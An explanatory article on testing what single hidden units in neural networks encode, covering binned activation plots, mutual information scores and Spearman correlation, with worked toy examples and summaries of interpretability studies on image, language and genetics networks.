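# Testing what single neurons encode by correlating their activations with a network's predictions: binned plots, Spearman correlation and the maximal information coefficient

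## What it means for a hidden unit to encode a target

An artificial neural network computes its output by passing numbers from its input through layers of simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, and usually nobody assigns a unit a job in advance. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned often study its units one at a time. They run many inputs through the network, record how strongly one unit responds to each, and compare those responses with a quantity such as the network's own prediction. A binned plot shows the average response at each level of the quantity. The Spearman correlation scores how consistently the response rises or falls with the quantity, and the maximal information coefficient (MIC) is a newer score for relations of any shape. Saying that a unit "encodes" the quantity can mean several different things, and a close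 match that is evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

### Layers, units and activations

The first layer of a network holds the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last holds the output. The layers in between are called hidden because their values appear in neither the data nor the output. Each hidden layer consists of units, which many papers call neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation on that input.

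Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example. The previous layer's activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6 = 0.666. The fixed function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0, and a ReLU unit can have this same activation for many quite different inputs.

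A convolutional image network slides a small filter across the image and produces a map with one response per position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the entire map a neuron, while others call it a channel and use "neuron" for a single position. Averaging the map over all positions gives one number per image, which can serve as the activation. For language, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) defines a neuron as one dimension of the vector that the network computes for each word, so a unit has one activation per word.

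### What the analyst records

The method needs two columns of numbers. For each of n inputs, the analyst records the activation of one unit, a, and the value of the target, t, which is the quantity the unit may encode. The result is a list of pairs (a₁, t₁), …, (aₙ, tₙ). Dalvi and colleagues built such data by running translation networks and language models over 20,000 sentences, saving the activations on every word, and pairing them with labels such as the word's part of speech. (They then fitted a classifier to all the units at once and ranked the units by their weights, where a single-unit analysis would take one column at a time.)

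A toy example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take eleven inputs on which a network predicts the numbers 0 to 10, and two of its hidden units:

| Prediction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
| Unit B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unit A's activation is the square of the prediction, so it rises across the whole range, slowly at first and then steeply. Unit B's activation rises to 5 in the middle of the range and then falls. Real units show more scatter, because two inputs with the same prediction can differ in many other ways that also affect the unit. In most networks this scatter isn't measurement error, since the same input always produces the same activation.

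### Tuning curves

The procedure comes from physiology. In single-cell recording, an experimenter places a microelectrode in or beside one nerve cell and counts the cell's impulses while varying a stimulus. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) traces interest in such correspondences between stimulus and firing back at least to the physiologist Edgar Adrian. The classic case is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of the cat. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that circular spots of light and dark had left the cells silent. Then in 1958, after hours of recording from a single cell, Hubel and Wiesel slid a black dot into their ophthalmoscope and the cell fired "like a machine gun". Their later experiments showed that many cells in this area fire according to the position and orientation of an edge.

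Plotting such a cell's firing rate against the orientation of the edge gives its tuning curve, which is bell-shaped and peaks at the orientation the cell responds to most. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define a tuning curve as the expected response r at each value θ of the stimulus property, f(θ) = E[r | θ]. If the curve is flat, the average response carries no information about the property, though the spread around that average still might. The rows for units A and B in the table are tuning curves with the network's prediction in place of the stimulus.

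Zorzi, Testolin and Stoianov (2013), in *Modeling language and cognition with deep unsupervised learning*, describe how to apply the technique to hidden units. Where they expect a monotonic response, one that only rises or only falls, they fit a regression between the property and the unit's activation. A unit is a candidate detector if the coefficient is large for that property and near zero for the others. Stoianov and Zorzi had used this method on a network that learned from 51,200 images of up to 32 rectangles. In its second hidden layer they found units whose activation followed the number of objects and hardly varied with their total area. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, those units responded monotonically to number, like unit A. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported units tuned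 to number, like unit B, in a network that had learned only to recognise objects. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports neurons with bell-shaped responses to number in every language model examined.

### Prediction, true label or property of the input

Physiologists correlate a cell's activity with the stimulus or with the animal's behaviour. An analyst of networks also has to choose a target, and can easily do so without noticing. The target may be the network's prediction (its output on the input), the true label (the correct answer), or some other property of the input, such as the brightness of an image. When a network is nearly always right, its predictions and the true labels are nearly the same, so a unit that correlates with one will also correlate with the other.

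Suppose a network counts dots. Four images contain 2, 4, 6 and 8 dots, the network outputs 2, 4, 8 and 6, and one of its hidden units has activations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. The first two images cannot show whether the unit follows the prediction or the true count, because the two are equal, and adding more correctly counted images would not help. On the last two images, the activation follows the wrong outputs. If the activations there had been 0.6 and 0.8, the unit would have carried the correct count even though the output was wrong. More dots also usually cover more area, so the unit might follow area instead of count. Only images that vary the area while holding the count fixed can show which one it follows.

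A network's predictions differ from the true answers only when it makes errors, so a good test set needs plenty of errors to show which of the two a unit encodes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and assembled a set of 800, balanced between right and wrong answers. They then trained probes, which are small models that predict a quantity from a layer's activations. Some probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and others predicted the first digit of the correct sum. In the deepest layers, the better probes exceeded 90% accuracy on both. Because half the answers were wrong, a probe that could recover only the model's answer would have scored about 50% on the correct one, so the activations must have held information about both.

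The probes may have been doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues found that the digits of the two numbers being added could already be decoded at layer 5, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, while the sum could be decoded only much deeper in the network. They conclude that the probes probably sharpen partial, noisy information about the result, and that the data do not establish that the network holds a clean copy of the correct answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) isolates the errors more directly by scoring its probes only on inputs where the model's output is wrong. All these probes read a whole layer. A single unit carries far less information, but the choice of inputs matters in the same way.

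A unit that follows a network's wrong predictions can still encode the target. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that the language model BERT, trained to sort grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If that is right, some internal state that normally marks verbs should be active on this noun, and finding it would help explain the mistake. Harding therefore includes the possibility of misrepresentation among the criteria for representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to a network that compares pairs of inputs. Part of the network misrepresents two different inputs as the same, which helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

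### Related, readable, used

Once the target is fixed, "this unit encodes the prediction" can still mean three things.

In the weakest sense, a unit encodes the prediction if its activation and the prediction are statistically related, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Units A and B both qualify, because the prediction determines the activation exactly in each case.

A stronger claim is that the prediction can be read from the unit alone. This is true of unit A, whose activation is the square of the prediction, but not of unit B. For unit B, an activation of 3 fits predictions of 3 and 7 equally well, and only the peak value of 5 is unambiguous. Always guessing the smaller candidate would be right for six of the eleven inputs. Kriegeskorte and Wei point to the same ambiguity in cells tuned to orientation, which can respond equally to two edges tilted by the same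 angle to either side of the preferred orientation. Reading several neurons together may resolve the ambiguity. For unit B, adding a second unit that is off for predictions up to 5 and on above 5 would be enough. The pair would be a minimal case of a distributed representation, in which several units jointly represent a quantity.

How well a target can be read from activations also depends on the function used to read it. The best straight line through unit A's data gives 1.75 where the prediction is 0 and 11.0 where it is 10, whereas taking the square root recovers every prediction exactly. In the addition experiment, a probe that fitted the digit as a linear function of the activations did poorly at every layer, while one that read the digit as an angle on a circle reached about 92%.

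The strongest claim is that the network uses the unit, so that information about the target passes through it on the way to the output. A list of activations and targets cannot establish this. For example, two units in the last hidden layer could have identical activations on every input, but connect to the output with weights of 1 and 0. Every correlation measure would give them the same score, although only the first affects the output. Telling them apart requires an intervention such as ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero or its average and observing how the output changes.

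A tree's rings carry information about its age, and a forester can read the age from them, but the tree itself does not use that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), which uses tree rings as its example of natural information, argues that a system can share a great deal of information with a variable and still contain no state that plays the role of representing it. For Baker and colleagues, correlation is only the first of four criteria for a neural representation. The activity must also have a causal effect on behaviour, the behaviour must fail without it, and there must be some account of what would count as error. They argue that correlation is not enough because neural processes are sure to have some statistical correspondence with all sorts of things they do not represent. This warning applies at least as strongly to artificial networks, with their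 thousands of units and dozens of candidate targets.

Language models sometimes seem not to use information that a probe can read from their hidden units. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a linear probe on a model's final layer, applied only to trials where the model had answered incorrectly. In one setting the probe recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, which the paper interprets as evidence that the information was "present but not used". *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* cautions that a probe's success on errors does not show that the model's output scores lack the information, or explain why the model chose the wrong answer. The correct answer may have had the second-highest score, just below the answer the model chose.

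If a network's prediction can be recovered from a single unit's activation, the two are related. But a network can make good use of unit B in combination with other units even when nobody could recover the prediction from B alone. A poor score on a single unit is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it.

### A network that detects natural selection

Riley, Mathieson and Mathieson (2024), in *Interpreting generative adversarial networks to infer natural selection from genetic data*, apply the method to a scientific problem. Their network takes a short stretch of the human genome, covering 36 positions at which people's DNA varies, and outputs a probability. They first trained it to tell real DNA from DNA simulated without natural selection, then trained it further on a few thousand simulated regions with and without selection, so that a high output would indicate selection.

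Population geneticists summarise such regions with standard statistics, and Riley and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned to compute them. They chose 61: nine counts of variants by how common they are, 35 distances between neighbouring variants, 15 measures of how strongly variants travel together, one measure of overall diversity, and the number of distinct sequences. They correlated each statistic with each of the 128 units in the last hidden layer and with the final probability. For the 7,808 correlations with hidden units, they used the Pearson coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits.

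No single unit correlated highly with any statistic. The largest correlations were around ±0.4, often with counts of rare variants, diversity, or measures of variants being inherited together. A straight line through one unit's activations therefore accounts for at best about 16% of the variance in a statistic (0.4 squared). The statistics correlated more strongly with the final probability. The network computes that probability from a weighted sum of the 128 units, so it can combine many weak signals, which would explain the difference.

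These numbers support the weakest of the three claims, with properties of the input as the targets. They do not show that any statistic can be read from a single unit. Riley and colleagues clustered the units by their correlations but did not intervene on them, so whether the network uses what the units encode remains unknown. For the 35 distances, even "learned to compute" would be too strong, because the network receives those distances directly as part of its input.

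Riley and colleagues also retrained the network to detect balancing selection, which keeps several variants of a gene in circulation. Given one selected and one neutral simulated region, the retrained network would rank the selected one higher about 92% of the time, yet its output showed no clear pattern of correlation with the 61 statistics. The team suggests that the standard statistics may not be informative about balancing selection. The pattern could also be missing because the output rises and then falls with a statistic, as unit B does with the prediction, or because it depends on several statistics in combination. A correlation coefficient cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a plot of the output against each statistic would at least show any rise and fall.

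## Plotting activations against outputs in bins

A scatter plot with one dot per input is enough to show a rise and fall when there are a few hundred inputs, but with millions the dots merge into a solid black mass. *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for large data sets in economics. A binned plot shows a few averages instead of the individual dots. Although it is easy to draw, it is also easily misread, because the choice of bins can make the same unit look informative or useless.

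### Building the plot

Each recorded pair consists of a unit's activation and a target, here the network's prediction. The analyst divides the range of one of these variables into intervals, or bins. When binning by prediction, the analyst computes the average activation, the spread of the activations and the number of inputs in each bin. The plot shows each average as a dot, the spread as a bar through the dot, and the counts underneath. Binning by the target estimates the unit's tuning curve, the kind of curve that *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) reports for hidden units in networks that model the mouse visual cortex.

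The bar needs a label, because some authors draw the standard deviation of the activations and others the standard error of their average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the count, so in a bin of 10,000 inputs it is a hundred times smaller. The bars can therefore look short even when a single activation gives almost no information about the prediction. The standard deviation is more useful for judging what a unit encodes.

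Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of inputs. In the earlier table, unit A's activation is the square of the prediction. If we group the inputs by this activation, four bins of width 25 hold 5, 3, 1 and 2 of the eleven inputs, with average predictions of 2, 6, 8 and 9.5. Four bins with counts as equal as possible hold 3, 3, 3 and 2 inputs, with averages of 1, 4, 7 and 9.5. Both plots rise, but the third dot in the first plot represents only one input.

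Real activations usually make this problem worse. Suppose 10,000 activations follow a bell curve, and the analyst divides the range within three standard deviations of the average into ten equal-width bins. A bin next to the centre holds about 2,260 inputs and the top bin about 70. If the predictions scatter equally in both, the average in the top bin is nearly six times as uncertain. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* favours equal-count bins for bell-shaped data for this reason. But with ten equal-count bins, the top one would run from 1.28 standard deviations above the average to the maximum, and any distinct pattern in the strongest 1% of activations would be lost in the bin's average.

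Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, illustrate another difference with 200 data points that form two peaks. Four equal-width bins preserve the peaks, which four equal-count bins lose because each holds 50 points. But one extreme value can stretch equal-width bins so far that most of the data fall into one of them. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* describes a compromise that uses three equal-width bins between the 5th and 95th percentiles and puts outliers in the end bins.

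Economists tend to use 10 or 20 bins out of habit, but Cattaneo and colleagues derive a number that balances the blurring from wide bins against the noise from narrow ones. Blurring can hide the peak of Unit B, whose activation rises to 5 and falls again. With one bin for predictions from 0 to 5 and another for 6 to 10, its average activations are 2.5 and 2.0. A simpler guide is Rice's rule, which *Time-surrogate variables enhance the association between cardiotocographic features and intrapartum hypoxic-ischemic encephalopathy* applies to fetal heart recordings. The rule sets the minimum number of bins at twice the cube root of the number of inputs, which means 20 bins for 1,000 inputs and 200 for a million. With any rule, redrawing the plot with half and twice as many bins is a quick way to check whether its shape depends on the bin count.

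### Which variable to bin

A binned plot shows the average of one variable within each bin of the other. Binning by prediction estimates E[a | t], the average activation a at each prediction t, which describes how the unit responds. Binning by activation instead estimates E[t | a], which describes what an observer could infer about the prediction from the unit's activation.

For unit B the two plots look nothing alike. Binned by prediction, the average activation has a clear peak. Binned by activation, the average prediction is flat:

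| Activation bin | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions in the bin | 0, 10 | 1, 9 | 2, 8 | 3, 7 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Average prediction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average if predictions 6 to 10 are three times as common | 7.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

The standard deviation of the predictions shrinks from 5 to 0 as the unit's activation rises, so a plot with bars for the spread is shaped like a funnel. The average predictions alone would make the unit look unrelated to the prediction.

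The last row of the table shows the same unit with a different mix of inputs. If the test set contains three times as many inputs with predictions above 5, the flat line becomes a steady fall from 7.5 to 5, and unit B looks like a detector of low predictions. The plot binned by prediction stays the same, because extra copies of the inputs in a bin don't change that bin's average. An analyst can therefore safely fill thin bins with inputs chosen only by the binned variable, but choosing them by the other variable changes the curve.

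Binning by prediction can miss a relation too. For example, a unit's activation might be 5 whenever the prediction is low, and 0 or 10, equally often, whenever it is high. The average activation is then 5 for both low and high predictions, but binning by activation separates them perfectly. Both plots use the same recorded pairs, so there is little reason not to draw both.

### What the averages hide

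If a bin has ten inputs, five with an activation of 1 and five with an activation of 9, the average is 5, a value the unit never takes on these inputs. The standard deviation is 4, but it could be the same for one broad cluster, so the error bar doesn't show that the activations form two separate groups.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Haider, Rizwan and colleagues found something similar in language models. They ran Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on news articles about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. In the units that ranked highest by activation, each topic's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped cluster around its own average, with limited overlap between topics. The clusters overlapped most in the lowest-ranked units. If an analyst binned one of the high-ranking units by article length, each dot would average over four clusters, and the curve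 could bend just because the longer articles were more often about business. The features that sparse autoencoders extract from a layer's activations can also have clusters. The 205 test cases in *ContextBench* (2025) include a few such features with two-peaked distributions.

A scatter plot can reveal clusters that a binned plot hides. For large data sets, Cattaneo and colleagues suggest plotting a small random sample, but they warn that a sample small enough to keep the plot readable may be too small to be reliable. A histogram of the activations in each bin suspected of hiding clusters also shows the gap between them, and it uses all the data.

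Averages also hide changes in spread. Cattaneo and colleagues simulated four data sets with different amounts of scatter, which in some of them varied along the horizontal axis, and all four gave identical binned plots. Quantile bands show the spread by drawing lines through the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of each bin. Where the outer lines move apart, the activation predicts the output less precisely. If the median is much closer to one outer line than the other, the distribution is lopsided.

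Bins at high activations often contain very few inputs. An average over three inputs can vary widely by chance, and a striking upturn at the right-hand edge of a plot often rests on about that many. Printing the number of inputs in each bin lets readers discount such points, and the analyst can merge the last few bins or collect more inputs for them.

ReLU units output exactly zero on many inputs. Suppose such a unit outputs 0 on 80 of the 100 inputs in a bin and 10 on the other 20. Its average is 2, the same as for a unit that outputs 2 every time. The two units differ in the share of inputs with a non-zero activation and in the average activation among those inputs, so it helps to plot each of these as its own curve. Multiplying the two values gives the bin's overall average.

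The zeros also make equal-count bins impossible when the analyst bins by activation. If 60% of the activations are zero, no set of cutoffs can divide them into quarters. *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits* describes this problem in nerve cells. A few cells were silent about half the time, so their spike counts could not be divided into more than two equal-count bins, and the analysis used two bins for every cell. For a ReLU unit, a better solution is one bin for zero and equal-count bins for the positive activations. The analyst can also record the weighted sum before ReLU, which can differ between inputs that ReLU sets to zero. In an ordinary layer, though, those differences don't affect the output, because the next layer receives zero for all of these inputs.

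A second property of the inputs can also distort the curve. In the dot-counting example, an analyst may want to plot activation against count with the covered area held constant. A common shortcut is to fit one straight line predicting activation from area and another predicting count from area, subtract the fits, and bin what is left. Cattaneo and colleagues show that this generally gives the wrong curve when the true relation between activation and count is not a straight line and count is correlated with area. They instead estimate the bin averages and the effect of area in a single regression.

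### Activation ranges in image networks

The target is often a category, such as the kind of object in a photograph, which has no average. The analyst can then bin by activation and plot the share of each category in each bin. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) drew such plots in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* for CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they hand-labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the unit more weakly.

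Images related to black and gay rights produced strongly negative values before ReLU, but that category contained only four images. The team took twenty more from a web search, without looking at their activations first, and found values roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. This is a good way to handle a category with few images. A binned plot that started at zero would not have shown the pattern.

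Oikarinen and Weng (2024) automated these charts in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* by using existing image labels. They ran ImageNet photographs through ResNet-50, an image classifier, treating each channel as a unit and averaging its activation map to one number per image. They divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum into eight equal-width bins and plotted the share of each class in each bin. Unit 136 responds to dog-like animals at lower activations and to snow and skiing at its highest. Descriptions based only on its top images therefore miss the dog-like animals. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels.

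The share of dog images in a bin needs to be compared with the base rate. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so dogs would make up over a tenth of a bin even if the unit did not respond to them. Only a share clearly above that suggests a response to dogs. The evidence for snow is limited because, as Oikarinen and Weng point out, the upper bins contain far fewer images.

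They also measured how much the rest of the range matters to the network by setting one unit's activation to zero at a time and recording the change in accuracy and loss (a measure of error) on every image. The 100 images that activated a unit most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for about 1.5% of its impact on average, so each had over seven times the impact of a typical image. The top 10% of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. A description based on the top 100 images therefore leaves out nearly all of the unit's impact.

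O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, found that a unit's mid-range activations can reveal a bias that its highest activations don't. They studied output units, whose activations are the network's raw scores for each class. They trained a small network to classify squares, ovals and hearts on images where squares tended to appear on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. Position alone gave the correct shape for about 60% of the training images.

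The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. Of six random images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. This makes sense if position contributes to the score, because a heart on the left gains a little and a square on the right loses a little, so both score near zero.

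Six images are weak evidence, but the same idea worked on photographs of faces. Blonde men made up only 1% of the training images for a network that classified hair as blonde or not. The network's accuracy on the group it classified worst (its worst-group accuracy) was 47.8%. O'Mahony and colleagues selected images with scores near zero and clustered them by their activations in the last hidden layer. One cluster contained blonde people with masculine features. After they retrained only the final layer on balanced data from the clusters, worst-group accuracy rose to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. For land and water birds on misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8%. An earlier method that clustered all the images, not just those with scores near zero, had reached 53.7% on faces and 76.2% on birds. The selection probably helped, but the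 two methods also retrain the network differently.

### Turning bins into a number

An analyst with thousands of units can't inspect every plot, but can summarise them with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Reducing maladaptive behavior in neuropsychiatric disorders using network modification* (Timme, 2025) computes it for 2,000 tiny networks that simulate an animal's choices. Each has four inputs (danger, food, alcohol and a risk in consuming), three hidden units, and four outputs (escape, eat, drink and wait). Half of the networks learned to drink alcohol despite the risk, and the other half learned to wait.

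Timme ran 1,000 test inputs through each network and cut each hidden unit's activations into four equal-count bins. The outputs were already 0 or 1, so they needed no binning. The score for a unit and an output is their mutual information divided by the unit's entropy, which is the uncertainty about which bin an activation falls in. With four equally likely bins, the entropy is 2 bits.

Three invented units illustrate the calculation. The table gives the share of inputs in each activation bin for which an output is 1:

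| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Mutual information | Divided by 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| Unit D | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| Unit E | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.09 bits | 0.05 |

Units C and D get the same score because mutual information ignores the order of the bins, so a peak scores as high as a rise. Unit E's activation removes less than a tenth of the uncertainty about the output, even though its climb from 25% to 75% would look impressive on a binned plot.

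The highest possible score here is 0.5, because a yes-or-no output has at most 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018), which compares hidden units with variables that particle physicists use, divides instead by the square root of the product of the two entropies. Unit C would score 0.71 on that scale, so normalised scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers divide by the same quantity.

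In Timme's networks, unit 1 carried the most information about escaping, unit 2 about eating and unit 3 about drinking. This result follows partly from how the units were numbered. Any of the three units in a network can take on a given role, so Timme grouped the units by their scores and numbered the group with the highest score for escaping 1, then the group with the highest score for eating 2. Silencing units 1, 2 and 3 provided better evidence, since it impaired escaping, eating and drinking respectively.

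Most units also carried some information about every input and output, and Timme concludes that their roles were not clearly separated. Some overlap between outputs is unavoidable because only one can be chosen at a time. A unit that signalled escape perfectly would also carry information about eating, since choosing escape rules out eating. For each input, Timme subtracted the information that the other inputs could account for.

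The number of bins matters more for these scores than for a plot. As *Decoding collective communications using information theory tools* notes, averages are fairly insensitive to binning, while entropy depends on it directly. Finer bins also leave fewer inputs in each combination of activation bin and output, so chance differences between combinations look like information. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* found that uncorrected estimates kept rising as the bins got smaller, even after shuffling had destroyed any real relation. Timme and Lapish informally suggest that more than ten observations per combination is ideal. Timme's 1,000 inputs average 125 for each of the eight combinations, and a standard approximation puts the upward bias at about 0.002 bits. With twenty bins on each variable, the same approximation puts the bias for two unrelated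 quantities at 0.26 bits, nearly three times the score of unit E before normalisation.

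## Spearman correlation and what it misses

A correlation coefficient summarizes the recorded pairs as a number from −1 to 1 without binning them, but it measures only one kind of relation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how consistently one variable rises or falls as the other rises.

### From values to ranks

For n inputs with activations a₁, …, aₙ and predictions t₁, …, tₙ, the Pearson correlation is

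r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where ā and t̄ are the averages. An input raises the numerator if its activation and prediction are both above average or both below, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The denominator sets the scale, so that points on a rising straight line give 1 and points on a falling one give −1.

For unit A, whose activation is the square of the prediction, the average activation over the eleven inputs is 35 and the average prediction is 5. The numerator is 1,100, and the two sums of squares are 11,858 and 110. That gives r = 1,100 / √(11,858 × 110) ≈ 0.96, slightly below 1 because the points lie on a curve.

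Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the same formula applied to ranks. The lowest activation gets rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and so on. The predictions are ranked the same way. Unit A's activations come in the same order as the predictions, so the two columns of ranks are identical and ρ is exactly 1.

When several inputs have the same activation, each gets the average of the positions they occupy together, a rule that *Evaluation of Gene Association Methods for Coexpression Network Construction* sets out for gene data. Unit B, which rises to 5 and falls again, has five such ties. The table also includes a new unit, F, which rises until the prediction is 8 and then drops:

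| Prediction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Unit B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank of unit B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Unit F | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Rank of unit F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

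The average rank is 6 in every row. For unit B, the input with prediction 0 adds (1 − 6)(1.5 − 6) = 22.5 to the numerator, and the input with prediction 10 adds (11 − 6)(1.5 − 6) = −22.5. These terms cancel, as do those of every other pair of tied inputs, and the peak adds nothing because its prediction has the average rank. So ρ and the Pearson correlation are both 0.

Textbooks often give the shortcut ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an input's two ranks. It is correct only when there are no ties, so it is a poor choice for ReLU units, which often output zero. For a unit that outputs zero on predictions 0 to 9 and is active only at 10, the shortcut gives 0.625 and the full formula gives 0.5.

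### What ranks ignore

Squaring a ReLU unit's activations, or taking the logarithm of positive ones, preserves their order and so doesn't change ρ. Likewise, a network's output probability and the corresponding log-odds have the same Spearman correlation with the unit's activations, but their Pearson correlations with those activations can differ considerably. Riley and colleagues' Pearson coefficients of around ±0.4 for the natural-selection network might therefore understate a relationship that is monotonic but strongly curved.

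Ranks also limit the influence of extreme values. If unit A's highest activation were 1,000 instead of 100, its Pearson correlation would fall from 0.96 to 0.57, but its Spearman correlation would still be 1. This is an advantage if the extreme activation is a fluke, but not if it is the one time the unit responds to the feature it encodes.

Spearman correlation assumes that the target has an order. Grades such as "none", "some" and "many" are enough, but kinds of object can't be ranked. Longitude is awkward because places at 179° east and 179° west are close together but get ranks at opposite ends of the list.

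### A score of 0 and a score of 0.91

A Spearman correlation of 0 means that the ranks have no overall upward or downward trend, not that the unit and the prediction are unrelated. Unit B scores 0 although the prediction determines its activation exactly. *A new coefficient of correlation* (2019) makes this its main criticism of three classical measures, Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's τ, which fail on non-monotonic relations even when the data contain no noise. *Coverage correlation* (2025) makes the same criticism of the two rank measures, Spearman and Kendall's τ. An analyst who sorts a layer's units by correlation will find the peaked ones at the bottom of the list.

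The zero also depends on unit B's peak being in the middle of the test set's predictions. If predictions above 5 are three times as common as the rest, the falling side of the tuning curve outweighs the rising side and ρ becomes −0.50, although the curve stays the same.

A high ρ can mislead too. For unit F the numerator is 100 and the sums of squares are 110 and 109, so ρ = 100 / √(110 × 109) ≈ 0.91. Yet its activation drops from 8 to 6 over the last two steps, and activations of 6 and 7 each occur at two different predictions. A unit whose activation rises all the way with a little scatter can have the same ρ. Only a plot will show the difference, which is important if the highest predictions are the ones that matter, as they would be for a network that raises an alarm.

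### Why rarely active units score low

Many units respond strongly to a small share of inputs and hardly at all to the rest. Spearman correlation handles such units badly, and the reason is easiest to see with a yes-or-no target. Suppose that 10 images out of 1,000 show snow. One unit's activations are all close to 10 on those images and are random numbers between 0 and 1 on the other 990. This unit detects snow perfectly, and its Pearson correlation with the snow label (1 for snow, 0 otherwise) is about 0.96.

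To find the Spearman correlation, start with the labels. The 990 zeros share the rank 495.5 and the ten ones share the rank 995.5. Shifting or stretching a column does not affect a correlation, so the labels 0 and 1 will serve just as well as these ranks. The calculation then needs three numbers:

- The snow images have activation ranks 991 to 1,000, which average 995.5. This is 495 above the overall average of 500.5. Since they are 1% of the images, the covariance of rank and label (the average product of their deviations) is 0.01 × 495 = 4.95.
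- The standard deviation of the ranks 1 to 1,000 is 288.7.
- The standard deviation of the labels is √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995.

Dividing the first by the product of the other two gives ρ = 4.95 / (288.7 × 0.0995) ≈ 0.17.

The square of this correlation is 0.03, so only 3% of the variation in the activation ranks is between snow images and the rest. The other 97% is among images with the same label, almost all of them without snow. Before ranking, the activations of the 990 images without snow all lay between 0 and 1, far below those of the snow images. Ranking spreads them evenly over 990 places, so their random order affects the correlation.

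For a large number of inputs, of which a share q contain the concept, the same steps give a ceiling of √(3q(1 − q)):

| Share of inputs with the concept | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible ρ | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

These ceilings apply when no two activations are equal. If the snow unit were a ReLU unit that output exactly zero on the other 990 images, those images would share one rank, and ρ would be almost 1. If the analyst instead recorded the weighted sum before ReLU, which differs slightly from image to image, ρ could fall to 0.17.

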